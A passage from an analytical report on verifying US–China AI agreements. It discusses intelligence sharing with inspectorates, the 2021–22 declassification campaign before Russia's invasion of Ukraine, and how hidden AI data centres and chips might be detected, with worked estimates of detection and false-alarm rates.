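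An intelligence service that shares information with inspectors risks exposing what it knows even if they keep the file secret, because a request to visit a particular building reveals to the host government that somebody knew about it. The inspectors also risk looking like an arm of the service that helps them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced the commission that December.

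The IAEA has faced a milder version of this charge. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how Russian diplomats began to call the agency's methods "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven". Russia worried that bad information could serve as a pretext for American interference in countries where it had interests. Iran's ambassador went further and accused Western countries of using the agency to get into the national security affairs of developing states.

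The informed state has influence because it chooses which intelligence to share. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, and *Briefly Noted* reports that this has brought more scrutiny to Iran and less to Pakistan. Even if every American report on Iran were true, the agency's attention would still follow American priorities.

Forged or doctored material is hard to test. Hibbs notes that a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, to hide how good its cameras are, which makes the picture harder to authenticate. The IAEA did catch one important forgery in early 2003, when it received documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger and found that one bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the agency, told the Security Council in March, 13 days before the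 invasion of Iraq began, that the documents were not authentic. Inspectors could establish this because they had the documents themselves, with names and dates, rather than a summary with those details removed.

Confidentiality also restricts the inspectorate more than the states that supply it with intelligence. In November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph that seemed to come from Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran's program had leaked the graph. Hibbs believes the IAEA had probably already seen it and debated whether it was genuine. The leak put pressure on the agency over evidence it could not discuss.

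Inspectors could avoid this dependence by collecting intelligence themselves. The Washington Institute has published a proposal to give the IAEA that ability. Carnegie and Carson think governments will rarely agree to this, because an inspectorate with its own spies could use them against any member.

### What an inspection adds to a secret alarm

The running example shows why an inspectorate could still be valuable. In the reporting scheme described earlier, an American alarm triggered a penalty of 0.62 for China, and the agreement was worth 0.97 per period. Suppose instead that an alarm only sends inspectors to the site, and that China is penalized only if they confirm a violation. If the inspectors are also wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of American intelligence, a compliant China is penalized in 0.25 percent of periods instead of 5 percent, and the agreement's value rises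 to about 0.998 per period.

Inspection also makes false accusations less harmful. Under the earlier scheme, China would have no reason to comply if the United States accused it constantly. With inspectors, constant accusations lead only to constant inspections, and the penalty depends only on what the inspectors find. The value is then 0.97 again, minus the nuisance of the visits.

Hosts may clean up a site before inspectors arrive, as Syria did. If inspectors confirm only half of the true alarms, the penalty has to rise to about 1.18, but the agreement is still worth more than 0.99. The scheme fails if Washington does not share its alarms with the inspectors, because then they never visit the site.

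### Who would receive intelligence about AI

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues gives this role to a Coalition Technical Body, which would pass all the intelligence it received to the US and Chinese governments. The two governments would have to agree on the body's director-general, and each could veto its decisions.

The draft's rules are almost the reverse of a confidentiality system, since the accused government would read the file and could block the finding. At the IAEA, Russia and China could vote against the report on Syria but could not stop it. Under the draft's rules, one vote from the accused government would have blocked it. Scher and colleagues chose these rules because they think no agreement can work without both powers, and they expect each to keep verifying compliance independently. The technical body would therefore add shared evidence where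 both governments allowed it, and private monitoring would continue everywhere else.

A more independent body would have trouble keeping secrets from these two members. The official tolerated some cyber espionage because most members were not capable of it. In a US–China agreement, the government described in the files would be the one most likely to break into the inspectorate's computers.

Inspectors could visit some sites at random to hide which visits came from a tip, but this protects the source well only when the tip is wrong. Suppose China has 1,000 buildings large enough for a forbidden cluster of chips, and one contains it. Inspectors visit nine buildings chosen at random and one because of an American tip. The nine random visits have less than a 1 percent chance of including the building with the cluster, so if inspectors go there, Beijing will suspect a source.

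Other proposals rely less on secret intelligence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both Chinese and Western institutions, starts by turning the aims of AI governance into specific, checkable claims. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. According to the paper, these mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

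Oversight depends most on people, such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists legal protection for whistleblowers as a mechanism and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Oversight produces shared evidence only if both governments accept the overseer, so it faces the problem of neutrality.

A proof requires less trust in whoever checks it. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If both governments can run the same check on the same proof, the result is public in the theorists' sense. But a proof about one training run gives no information about undeclared runs.

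Infrastructure could make such checks routine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which data centres install verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked runs computations that keep the underlying information private. The second data centre would be the neutral recipient, and the two governments would need to trust its equipment more than its staff. They would still have to agree on who builds the equipment, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

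Proofs and infrastructure could therefore provide shared evidence at declared sites, but suspicions about undeclared sites would still start with national intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

For undeclared sites, the two governments might find it easier to accept a body that reports measurements without ruling on whether a site broke the agreement. Its inspectors could count the chips in a building, record its power use, and give both governments the same figures. Such a body would need less of a reputation for neutrality than the IAEA, particularly if American and Chinese inspectors took the readings together, but it would still need permission to enter the building.

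## Declassification before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

A government with no inspectorate to turn to can publish some of its intelligence itself. The United States and Britain did so on an unusual scale in the winter of 2021–22, when they warned publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. The invasion soon proved them right, though events rarely confirm secret intelligence so clearly.

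### From a private warning to daily disclosures

In mid-October 2021, American security chiefs told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how Biden first tried a private warning. He sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow, and in early November Burns spoke by telephone to Vladimir Putin, who was in Sochi. Burns was to show Putin that he had lost the advantage of surprise, without revealing how the United States knew about his plans. Burns left feeling that he had made no progress.

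On the way home, the American team gave European and NATO governments a more detailed briefing. Many doubted it, and Biden told his officials to share more. The table shows the main steps and how much of each claim an outsider could check at the time.

| Date | What the governments disclosed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Early November 2021** | Burns tells Putin, and then the allies, what Washington knows. | Nothing |
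| **December 3** | The Washington Post reports American intelligence on a planned offensive with 175,000 troops. | Troop positions, in commercial satellite images |
| **January 2022** | Washington says Russia is preparing a staged attack as a pretext. London says Moscow plans to install a friendly government in Kyiv. | Almost nothing |
| **February 3** | Washington says the staged attack may include a film with fake victims. | Nothing |
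| **Mid-February** | Washington and its allies say that Russia's announced troop withdrawal is false. | Troop movements, in satellite images and online videos |
| **February 18** | Biden says he is convinced that Putin has decided to invade. | Nothing until the invasion on February 24 |

The Intercept (2022) reported that Russia had done little to conceal its troop deployments, which American intelligence first noticed in April 2021. Most of the soldiers then went back to their bases, so a second build-up in the autumn could have been another false start. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) points out that Russia was also moving field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition, which it would hardly have needed for a bluff. The troops were easy to see, but only secret intelligence could support the claims about Putin's intentions and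 the alleged plots. Jake Harrington argued in War on the Rocks in March 2022 that the disclosures might have had their biggest effect by closing the gap between what Russia could do and what it meant to do.

### Clearing secrets for release

The agency that classifies intelligence also has the authority to declassify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. White House staff therefore had to send their requests to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which agreed on wording with the agencies that had produced the intelligence. Calabresi reports that officials learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics instead of complete reports. For the December story, they found commercial photographs of the troops that American spy satellites had seen, so they could publish pictures without revealing how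 good the satellites' cameras were.

As requests multiplied, the White House introduced a standard form that recorded where the intelligence came from, who would use it and why. Officials could request only judgements that analysts held with high confidence, because weaker judgements about Iraq had proved false. Intelligence agencies already had a similar practice of writing tearlines for terrorist threats, which the National Intelligence University (2024) describes as portions of a report approved for disclosure that give a usable warning while protecting the source.

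Dylan and Maguire distinguish raw intelligence, such as an intercepted call, from finished reports that assess it and from public statements that give only the conclusions. Most public releases on Ukraine gave only conclusions. Allied governments received much more in private, including some raw intelligence.

The caution had good historical reasons. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to a safer cipher, and for about two decades Britain lost much of its ability to read high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages. There is no public account of whether the United States or Britain lost any sources because of the disclosures of 2021–22.

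Protecting sources also made the claims less convincing. When State Department spokesman Ned Price described the alleged film on February 3, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price replied that he had just delivered it, and Lee said Price had only made allegations. Price could not offer more without risking the source.

### Who disbelieved the warnings

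A senior American intelligence official told Calabresi that the French and Germans had thought Washington was overreacting, since Russia had "too much to lose" by invading. French military intelligence judged that conquering Ukraine would be enormously expensive and that Putin had other options. Its chief lost his job a few weeks into the war. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

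The Ukrainian government also doubted until the invasion that Russia would attack on such a scale. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that the warnings were causing panic, and later said that open preparations for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. His public doubts are therefore weak evidence of what he believed in private.

The sceptics were right that an invasion would do Russia serious harm, but wrong to assume that Putin thought so too. American analysts read Putin's intentions correctly but expected a quick Russian victory, as the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, acknowledged in March 2022, according to The Intercept (2022).

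In the theoretical models, a shared signal helps because everyone knows what to do when it arrives. Before the invasion, NATO governments shared the photographs and much of the secret intelligence but disagreed about what would happen next. Two governments that shared evidence about a data centre could also disagree unless they had agreed beforehand on what would count as a violation.

### Deterring the invasion

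The disclosures did not prevent the war, but they may have delayed it. The White House spokesman John Kirby told Calabresi that they "bought at least a week". The Winter Olympics in Beijing would explain a delay at least as well. They ended on February 20, four days before the invasion, and officials had expected Putin to wait until then anyway. Dylan and Maguire cite press reports that China had asked for this.

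Making Putin's plans public may even have made it harder for him to change his mind. Dylan and Maguire ask whether he could still have backed down without losing face. If he had, the warnings would have looked wrong, and people would have been less likely to believe later warnings.

In a 2023 article on disclosure as a form of coercion, Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman argue that publishing intelligence can force an adversary to change its plans and can mobilize other governments against it. Their main case is Israel's use of disclosure, from 2017, against Hezbollah's missile factories in Lebanon. Israel benefited whenever Hezbollah had to adjust its operations, even if the group kept its missiles. Disclosure can fail against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public pressure, and Putin seems to have been both.

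The White House used the method again in September 2023, when Serbia massed troops near Kosovo. American officials released details of the deployment within two days, and the Serbian forces began to pull back days later. Britain was also sending more troops to Kosovo and European governments were applying pressure, so the disclosure was only one possible cause. Months of disclosures failed to stop North Korea from supplying weapons to Russia. Disclosure seems more likely to deter a government that has not yet committed itself, but these cases are too few to establish that.

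### Denying Russia a pretext

Russia went ahead with a pretext despite the American warnings. On February 18 an explosion shook Donetsk, in the part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, and their leaders called on Moscow to intervene. According to Calabresi, this gave Russia no diplomatic cover. The warnings had prepared journalists to be suspicious, but Russia's fabrications were also clumsy, and Dylan and Maguire describe how independent investigators quickly exposed them using public information. So it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the failure.

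A good pretext for the invasion could have reduced American support for Ukraine. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports survey experiments on Americans from the day of the invasion and from February 2024. Some false Russian justifications for the war reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, and highly emotional ones were particularly effective. A film of murdered civilians would have been that kind of justification.

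Correcting such claims has limited effects. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. Fact-checks reduced belief in pro-Russian falsehoods, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported. The experiments tested only corrections of claims already in circulation. Warning people before the claims spread, as the United States did, may work better.

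### Uniting the allies

The campaign's best claim to success is that it helped the United States rally its allies and coordinate sanctions quickly. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in CISAC's *Open Secrets*, calls the disclosures very effective for this reason.

In Germany, the disclosures seem to have changed what the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said about Russia, but policy changed only in response to Russia's actions. In December he was still talking about a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and had dismissed as "ridiculous" Putin's claim of a genocide in eastern Ukraine. But he would not publicly threaten to cancel the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia or agree to send Ukraine weapons. He halted approval of the pipeline only after Russia had recognized the breakaway regions, and agreed to send weapons only after the invasion.

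Making the warnings public also made private briefings harder for allied leaders to set aside. Once newspapers had widely reported the warnings, leaders had to answer questions about them from their own legislators and voters.

### Credibility after Iraq

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq to the UN Security Council. Nobody found such weapons after the invasion of Iraq, as the American legal forum Just Security recalls. Russian officials brought this up in 2022 whenever Washington or London disclosed something about Ukraine. Critics also mocked warnings of an invasion that had not yet come, and RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes the danger of seeming to raise false alarms.

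The invasion was strong evidence against these critics. Some more specific warnings also held up. After evidence of atrocities emerged near Kyiv, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, recalled that the United States had disclosed before the war that Russia planned to use violence against civilians who opposed the invasion, according to ABC News' *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia*.

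This success did not make American accusations persuasive everywhere. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court.

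Their model explains how an accusation can backfire. Let π be the probability a person gives to the charge beforehand, and σ the chance that the accuser gets such things right. After hearing the accusation, the person's belief becomes

πσ / [πσ + (1 − π)(1 − σ)].

Suppose a person initially believes there is a 40 percent chance that the accused is guilty. If this person thinks the accuser is right 80 percent of the time, an accusation raises that estimate to 73 percent. If they think the accuser is right half the time, it stays at 40 percent. If they think the accuser is right only 40 percent of the time, it falls to 31 percent, because an accusation from such a source is evidence of innocence.

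The American accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt among people with below-median trust in the United States. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 3.2 points among those who had initially doubted Russia's guilt and by 4.4 points among those who had not. The accusation had no clear effect on people who trusted the United States more. The court's accusation had almost no effect on average. It raised belief by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, although the evidence for this is weak. Trust in the United States as a source also fell by about 1.5 points among people who read its accusation, while trust in the court rose by 1.8 points among people who read the court's.

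These effects are small, and the experiment tested an accusation made without supporting intelligence, but most of the public claims about Russian plots were made that way too. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) found in survey experiments that commercial satellite images strengthened or weakened the effect of a government's claims, depending on what the images showed. This supports the decision to release the December estimate with such images.

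More recent American disclosures may have weakened some of the credibility gained in 2022. The Freedom of the Press Foundation cites the Trump administration's declassification of a low-confidence assessment of the origins of COVID-19 as an example of releasing information to score political points. Under the earlier rule, officials could not have requested the assessment's release. In a televised address on July 16, 2026, President Trump presented declassified documents that he said showed, among other things, that China had acquired American voter data on a large scale. An essay carried by TPI Media Group warns that such a document may be only a fragment, a draft or one source's claim. Another part of the essay, in Columbia Gorge News, argues that the government's files almost certainly contain a report that seems to support nearly any serious allegation. A reader who sees only the chosen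 report can't tell how much weight analysts gave it.

### The same method against a hidden training run

The National Intelligence University reports that policymakers see this kind of advance disclosure as a possible model for dealing with China. One precedent is the response to the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. When Beijing said the balloon was collecting weather data, the Biden administration quickly declassified intelligence on China's aerial surveillance, according to The Cipher Brief's *Global Democracy is in Trouble. The U.S. Intelligence Community Can Help*. But people had also seen the balloon from the ground, and the US Navy recovered the wreckage.

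American claims about Chinese AI have had less public evidence behind them. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told reporters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around American export controls. The official also said that DeepSeek had many of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used different chips that it had bought lawfully. Outsiders had no way to tell which account was correct. The American warnings of 2026 about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, concerned copying and not a breach of any agreed limit.

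An accusation about a secret training run would probably resemble the January claims about Russian plots more than the December estimate of troops, because commercial images might show the building but not what its chips were computing. The invasion settled the argument about Russia twelve weeks after the December story, but a training run can end without anyone outside noticing. If its product later appeared, the developer could credit better methods instead of forbidden computing power. If the accusation led Beijing to stop the run, Washington would have even less evidence that it had been right.

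Disclosure would also do more harm under an AI agreement. Russia could not hide an invasion force that size, even once it knew it was being watched, and Washington needed its sources on the invasion plan most in the months before the attack. Under an AI agreement, states would need their sources for many years, and a state that learned how its rival had found one site could hide the next one better. In the running example, the two-mode belief-free agreement fails once the chance of detecting racing drops below about 42 percent. If one source accounted for much of that chance, publishing its findings to prove a single violation could leave nothing to deter later violations.

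But Washington may not need to convince the public if it only wants Beijing to know that it is alarmed. Burns conveyed Washington's alarm to Putin in one telephone call, using intelligence that officials had edited to protect its sources. The call did not stop Putin, who wanted Ukraine more than he feared the consequences. A government that valued an AI agreement would have more reason to respond, either by stopping the run or, if the alarm was false, by offering to show what the building was for.

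## Technical studies: what intelligence could detect of a hidden AI program

The running example assumed that a state's intelligence notices racing 95 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Nobody has published measurements of either rate for AI. Researchers have estimated how large a data centre must be before it looks unusual, and how many of the world's AI chips investigators can trace. This work mainly concerns missed violations, and there is much less evidence on false alarms.

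### Cooling, power and size

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors or on the roof. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how this equipment changes with the size of the site, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small would be unusual. Smaller clusters do not have this distinguishing feature.

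| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary sites with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

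*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable from above if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state did try to hide its sites, analysts could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

A data centre's steady load can help identify it in electricity records, but many sites would be candidates. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, and it probably missed many in China. Factories and cryptocurrency mines would be candidates too. A foreign service would also need the utility's cooperation, or covert access to its files, to see the records.

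The detectable signs of a hidden AI program depend on how much power it uses, but an AI agreement would probably limit computing capacity. As chips become more efficient, a building with the same cooling towers can hold a more powerful cluster.

### The test behind the 10,000 figure

*How to Catch a GPU* warns that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognizing data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The true detection limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

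*How to Catch a GPU* does not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, so it is unclear how much the perfect score there shows. If there were 20 sites, a classifier with a true detection rate of 86 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, a classifier with a 97 percent rate would have about the same chance. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

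The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier. Without one, finding all the data centres does not show that the classifier can distinguish them from other large buildings.

Intelligence agencies may do better than this, since they have sharper images and can combine them with secret sources. How much better is hard to estimate from public information.

### What the agreement forbids

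A detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be adequate or nearly useless, depending on the rule a state is trying to check. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals to prohibit training runs above a fixed number of computing operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit if every H100-equivalent performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

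| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| **10,000** | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

The strictest limit comes from the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues. A site too small for satellites to recognize could exceed it in a month. The draft's monitoring threshold is 16 H100 chips, about 1/600 the size of the sites that are mostly detectable. Under the loosest limit, a state would need nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents to finish a forbidden run within a year.

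A loose limit is therefore much easier to monitor, but it may not stay useful for long. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. To prevent the same danger, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, bringing it closer to the sizes at which detection fails.

### What other sources add

Satellite imagery is the natural first step in screening sites. Where aircraft are allowed to fly, they can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail, but like satellites, they show only the outside.

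*How to Catch a GPU* rates intercepted network traffic as at best a weak signal. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but they do so over the cluster's internal network, and the traffic that enters and leaves the site is modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they are little use for searching a country, but they can help to confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site.

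Smaller sites produce less human and documentary evidence, as well as less physical evidence, because they employ fewer people and leave fewer permits and sales records. No figures exist for how often an agent or whistleblower would report a hidden cluster.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six use satellites, five protect whistleblowers, four include human intelligence or interviews, and only two include signals or cyber intelligence. The plan from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring with human sources and whistleblowers.

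The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. The agencies would combine intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip trade. One reason IFP gives is that if governments strike a deal before dedicated verification technology is ready, their intelligence agencies will probably have to judge whether the other side is complying.

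### Counting chips

Analysts can also look for missing chips, which is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The US government knows more about those companies than about China's own chip factories, so a count without Chinese cooperation would be least reliable for chips made in China.

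*How to Catch a GPU* cites data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. By its estimate, investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That roughly caps the size of a hidden cluster, but the cap is very high, since a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and public catalogues had located data centres holding only 15 percent of the chips.

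Smuggling gives some idea of how well chip tracing works against people who want to avoid it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers evading American export controls brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to assume what share of diverted computing power becomes public. Its median assumption was 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate based on known diversions was 530,000, and a second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales volumes, was 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend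 on guesses about what investigators never saw.

A 25 percent chance of detection would be far too low for the two-mode agreement in the running example, which fails below about 42 percent. But this figure likely understates a state's chance of detecting a hidden program. Epoch AI's rate is the share of smuggled computing power that reporters and prosecutors discover, whereas a state needs to detect only one part of a large program to become suspicious. Intelligence services may also know of cases that are not public.

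Trade records can miss most diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. In a single criminal case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth.

Records can also raise suspicion without proving wrongdoing. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference might be due to smuggling or have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

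### The 98.5 percent estimate

The most optimistic estimate of chip tracing assumes that both governments help. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its writers call it a recommendation, not a prediction. As Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. They could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

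The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal. Under these assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80 percent interval based on the judgement of forecasters, who describe their uncertainty as substantial. A longer negotiation would give a state more time to prepare.

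The small percentages still amount to a lot of computing power. The supplement's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that American intelligence finds the project later. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million. At the power use of today's H100s, 500,000 would need about 500 megawatts, fifty times as much as a site that satellites can usually recognize.

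Alexander also writes that Washington could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit, which is a much stronger claim than tracing 98.5 percent of the world's. China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the untraced 1.5 percent of the world's chips were all in China, Beijing would be hiding about a sixth of its own stock.

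The AI Futures Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips. That time depends heavily on how many new algorithms reach the hidden project from outside, since better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. The plan therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress.

### How often an alarm would be true

Even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare and there are many places to look. To use invented numbers, suppose that China has 500 innocent sites that use enough power for a forbidden cluster and, in one year in ten, one guilty site as well. American analysts review every site once a year. Each source flags a guilty site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 5 percent of the time.

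Washington might treat a site as suspicious when one source flags it, or might wait until two or three sources all do. If the sources err independently, the share of alarms that are true when *k* sources must agree is

0.1 × 0.9ᵏ / (0.1 × 0.9ᵏ + 500 × 0.05ᵏ).

The table gives the results for a hundred years. Its last column shows how often at least one innocent site raises an alarm.

| Sources that must agree | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Years with a false alarm |
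|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 9 | 2,500 | 0.4% | Practically all |
| **Two** | 8 | 125 | 6% | 71% |
| **Three** | 7 | 6 | 54% | 6% |

The 5 percent false-alarm rate in the running example applied to a whole country. To keep the country's rate at 5 percent across 500 sites, American analysts could wrongly flag each site only about once in 10,000 reviews.

These rates determine whether the two-mode agreement is possible. Suppose the two states monitor each other this way and each period lasts a year. If two sources are enough for an alarm, a compliant state sets off an alarm in 71 percent of years and a racing state in 95 percent. The difference is too small to deter racing. If three sources must agree, the figures fall to 6 and 75 percent, and the agreement is worth 0.96 per period. The stricter standard misses more than a quarter of guilty sites each year, but it works better because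 an alarm now distinguishes racing from restraint.

To miss as few violations as possible, Washington could investigate any site flagged by even one of the same three sources. It would then catch 99.9 percent of violations but also face about 70 false alarms a year. This policy might be sensible if the response to a flag is another satellite pass, but disastrous if the response is retaliation.

The results also depend on how much Washington distrusted Beijing to begin with. If China had a guilty site in half of all years, 85 percent of the three-source alarms would be true. Looking for smaller clusters would make a larger share of the alarms false. With 20,000 candidate buildings and the same error rates, only about 3 percent of the three-source alarms would be true, and the error rates would probably be worse.

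The most doubtful assumption is that the sources are independent. *How to Catch a GPU* treats images and power records as independent channels, which holds for a smelter, since it uses a lot of electricity but looks nothing like a data centre. An ordinary commercial data centre, however, has cooling towers, steady power use and chip purchases, so all three sources would produce the same false alarm. If such sites account for most false alarms, using three sources may be hardly better than using one.

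How much doubt to accept is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes the negotiations in early 1963 for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, though neither number followed from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Governments could likewise exempt AI clusters too small to monitor, but only if they are willing to tolerate what those clusters can do.

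### What no image shows

Finding a data centre does not show whether anyone has broken an agreement that limits training. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that knowing a model's total training operations, or the share of computing that goes to training, would not be enough to rule out covert AI development. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run when they use more computing to answer a question. An intelligence service that watched only for large training runs would miss these gains.

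This uncertainty also affects plans that rely on threats instead of treaties. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter each other from rushing towards superintelligence, which requires them to see how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that judging rivals' progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

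Meters that record a data centre's power use in detail might reveal what type of workload it is running, because different types draw power in different patterns. But IFP notes that operators would have to attach the meters to equipment inside the building, and that the technology is still immature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. Until such meters exist and the host agrees to install them, a foreign government that wants to know what the chips are doing will depend on people who work at the site or on access to its computers.

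## Commercial satellite images and open data as shared evidence on AI infrastructure

Researchers outside government also look for data centres and publish what they find. They estimate a site's computing capacity from commercial satellite images, building permits and company filings. Officials in Washington and Beijing can read and check the same results, so this work could supply part of the public signal that classified intelligence cannot.

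### From cooling units to computing capacity

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a public catalogue of the largest AI data centres, which it first called the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts go from a rumour to a number:

1. They find a candidate site through company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. Free, low-resolution satellite images then show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs.
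2. They check for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these.
3. They look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number and size of the generators.
4. They count the cooling units in images sharp enough to show individual fans, with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts the type, number and size of the units into cooling capacity.
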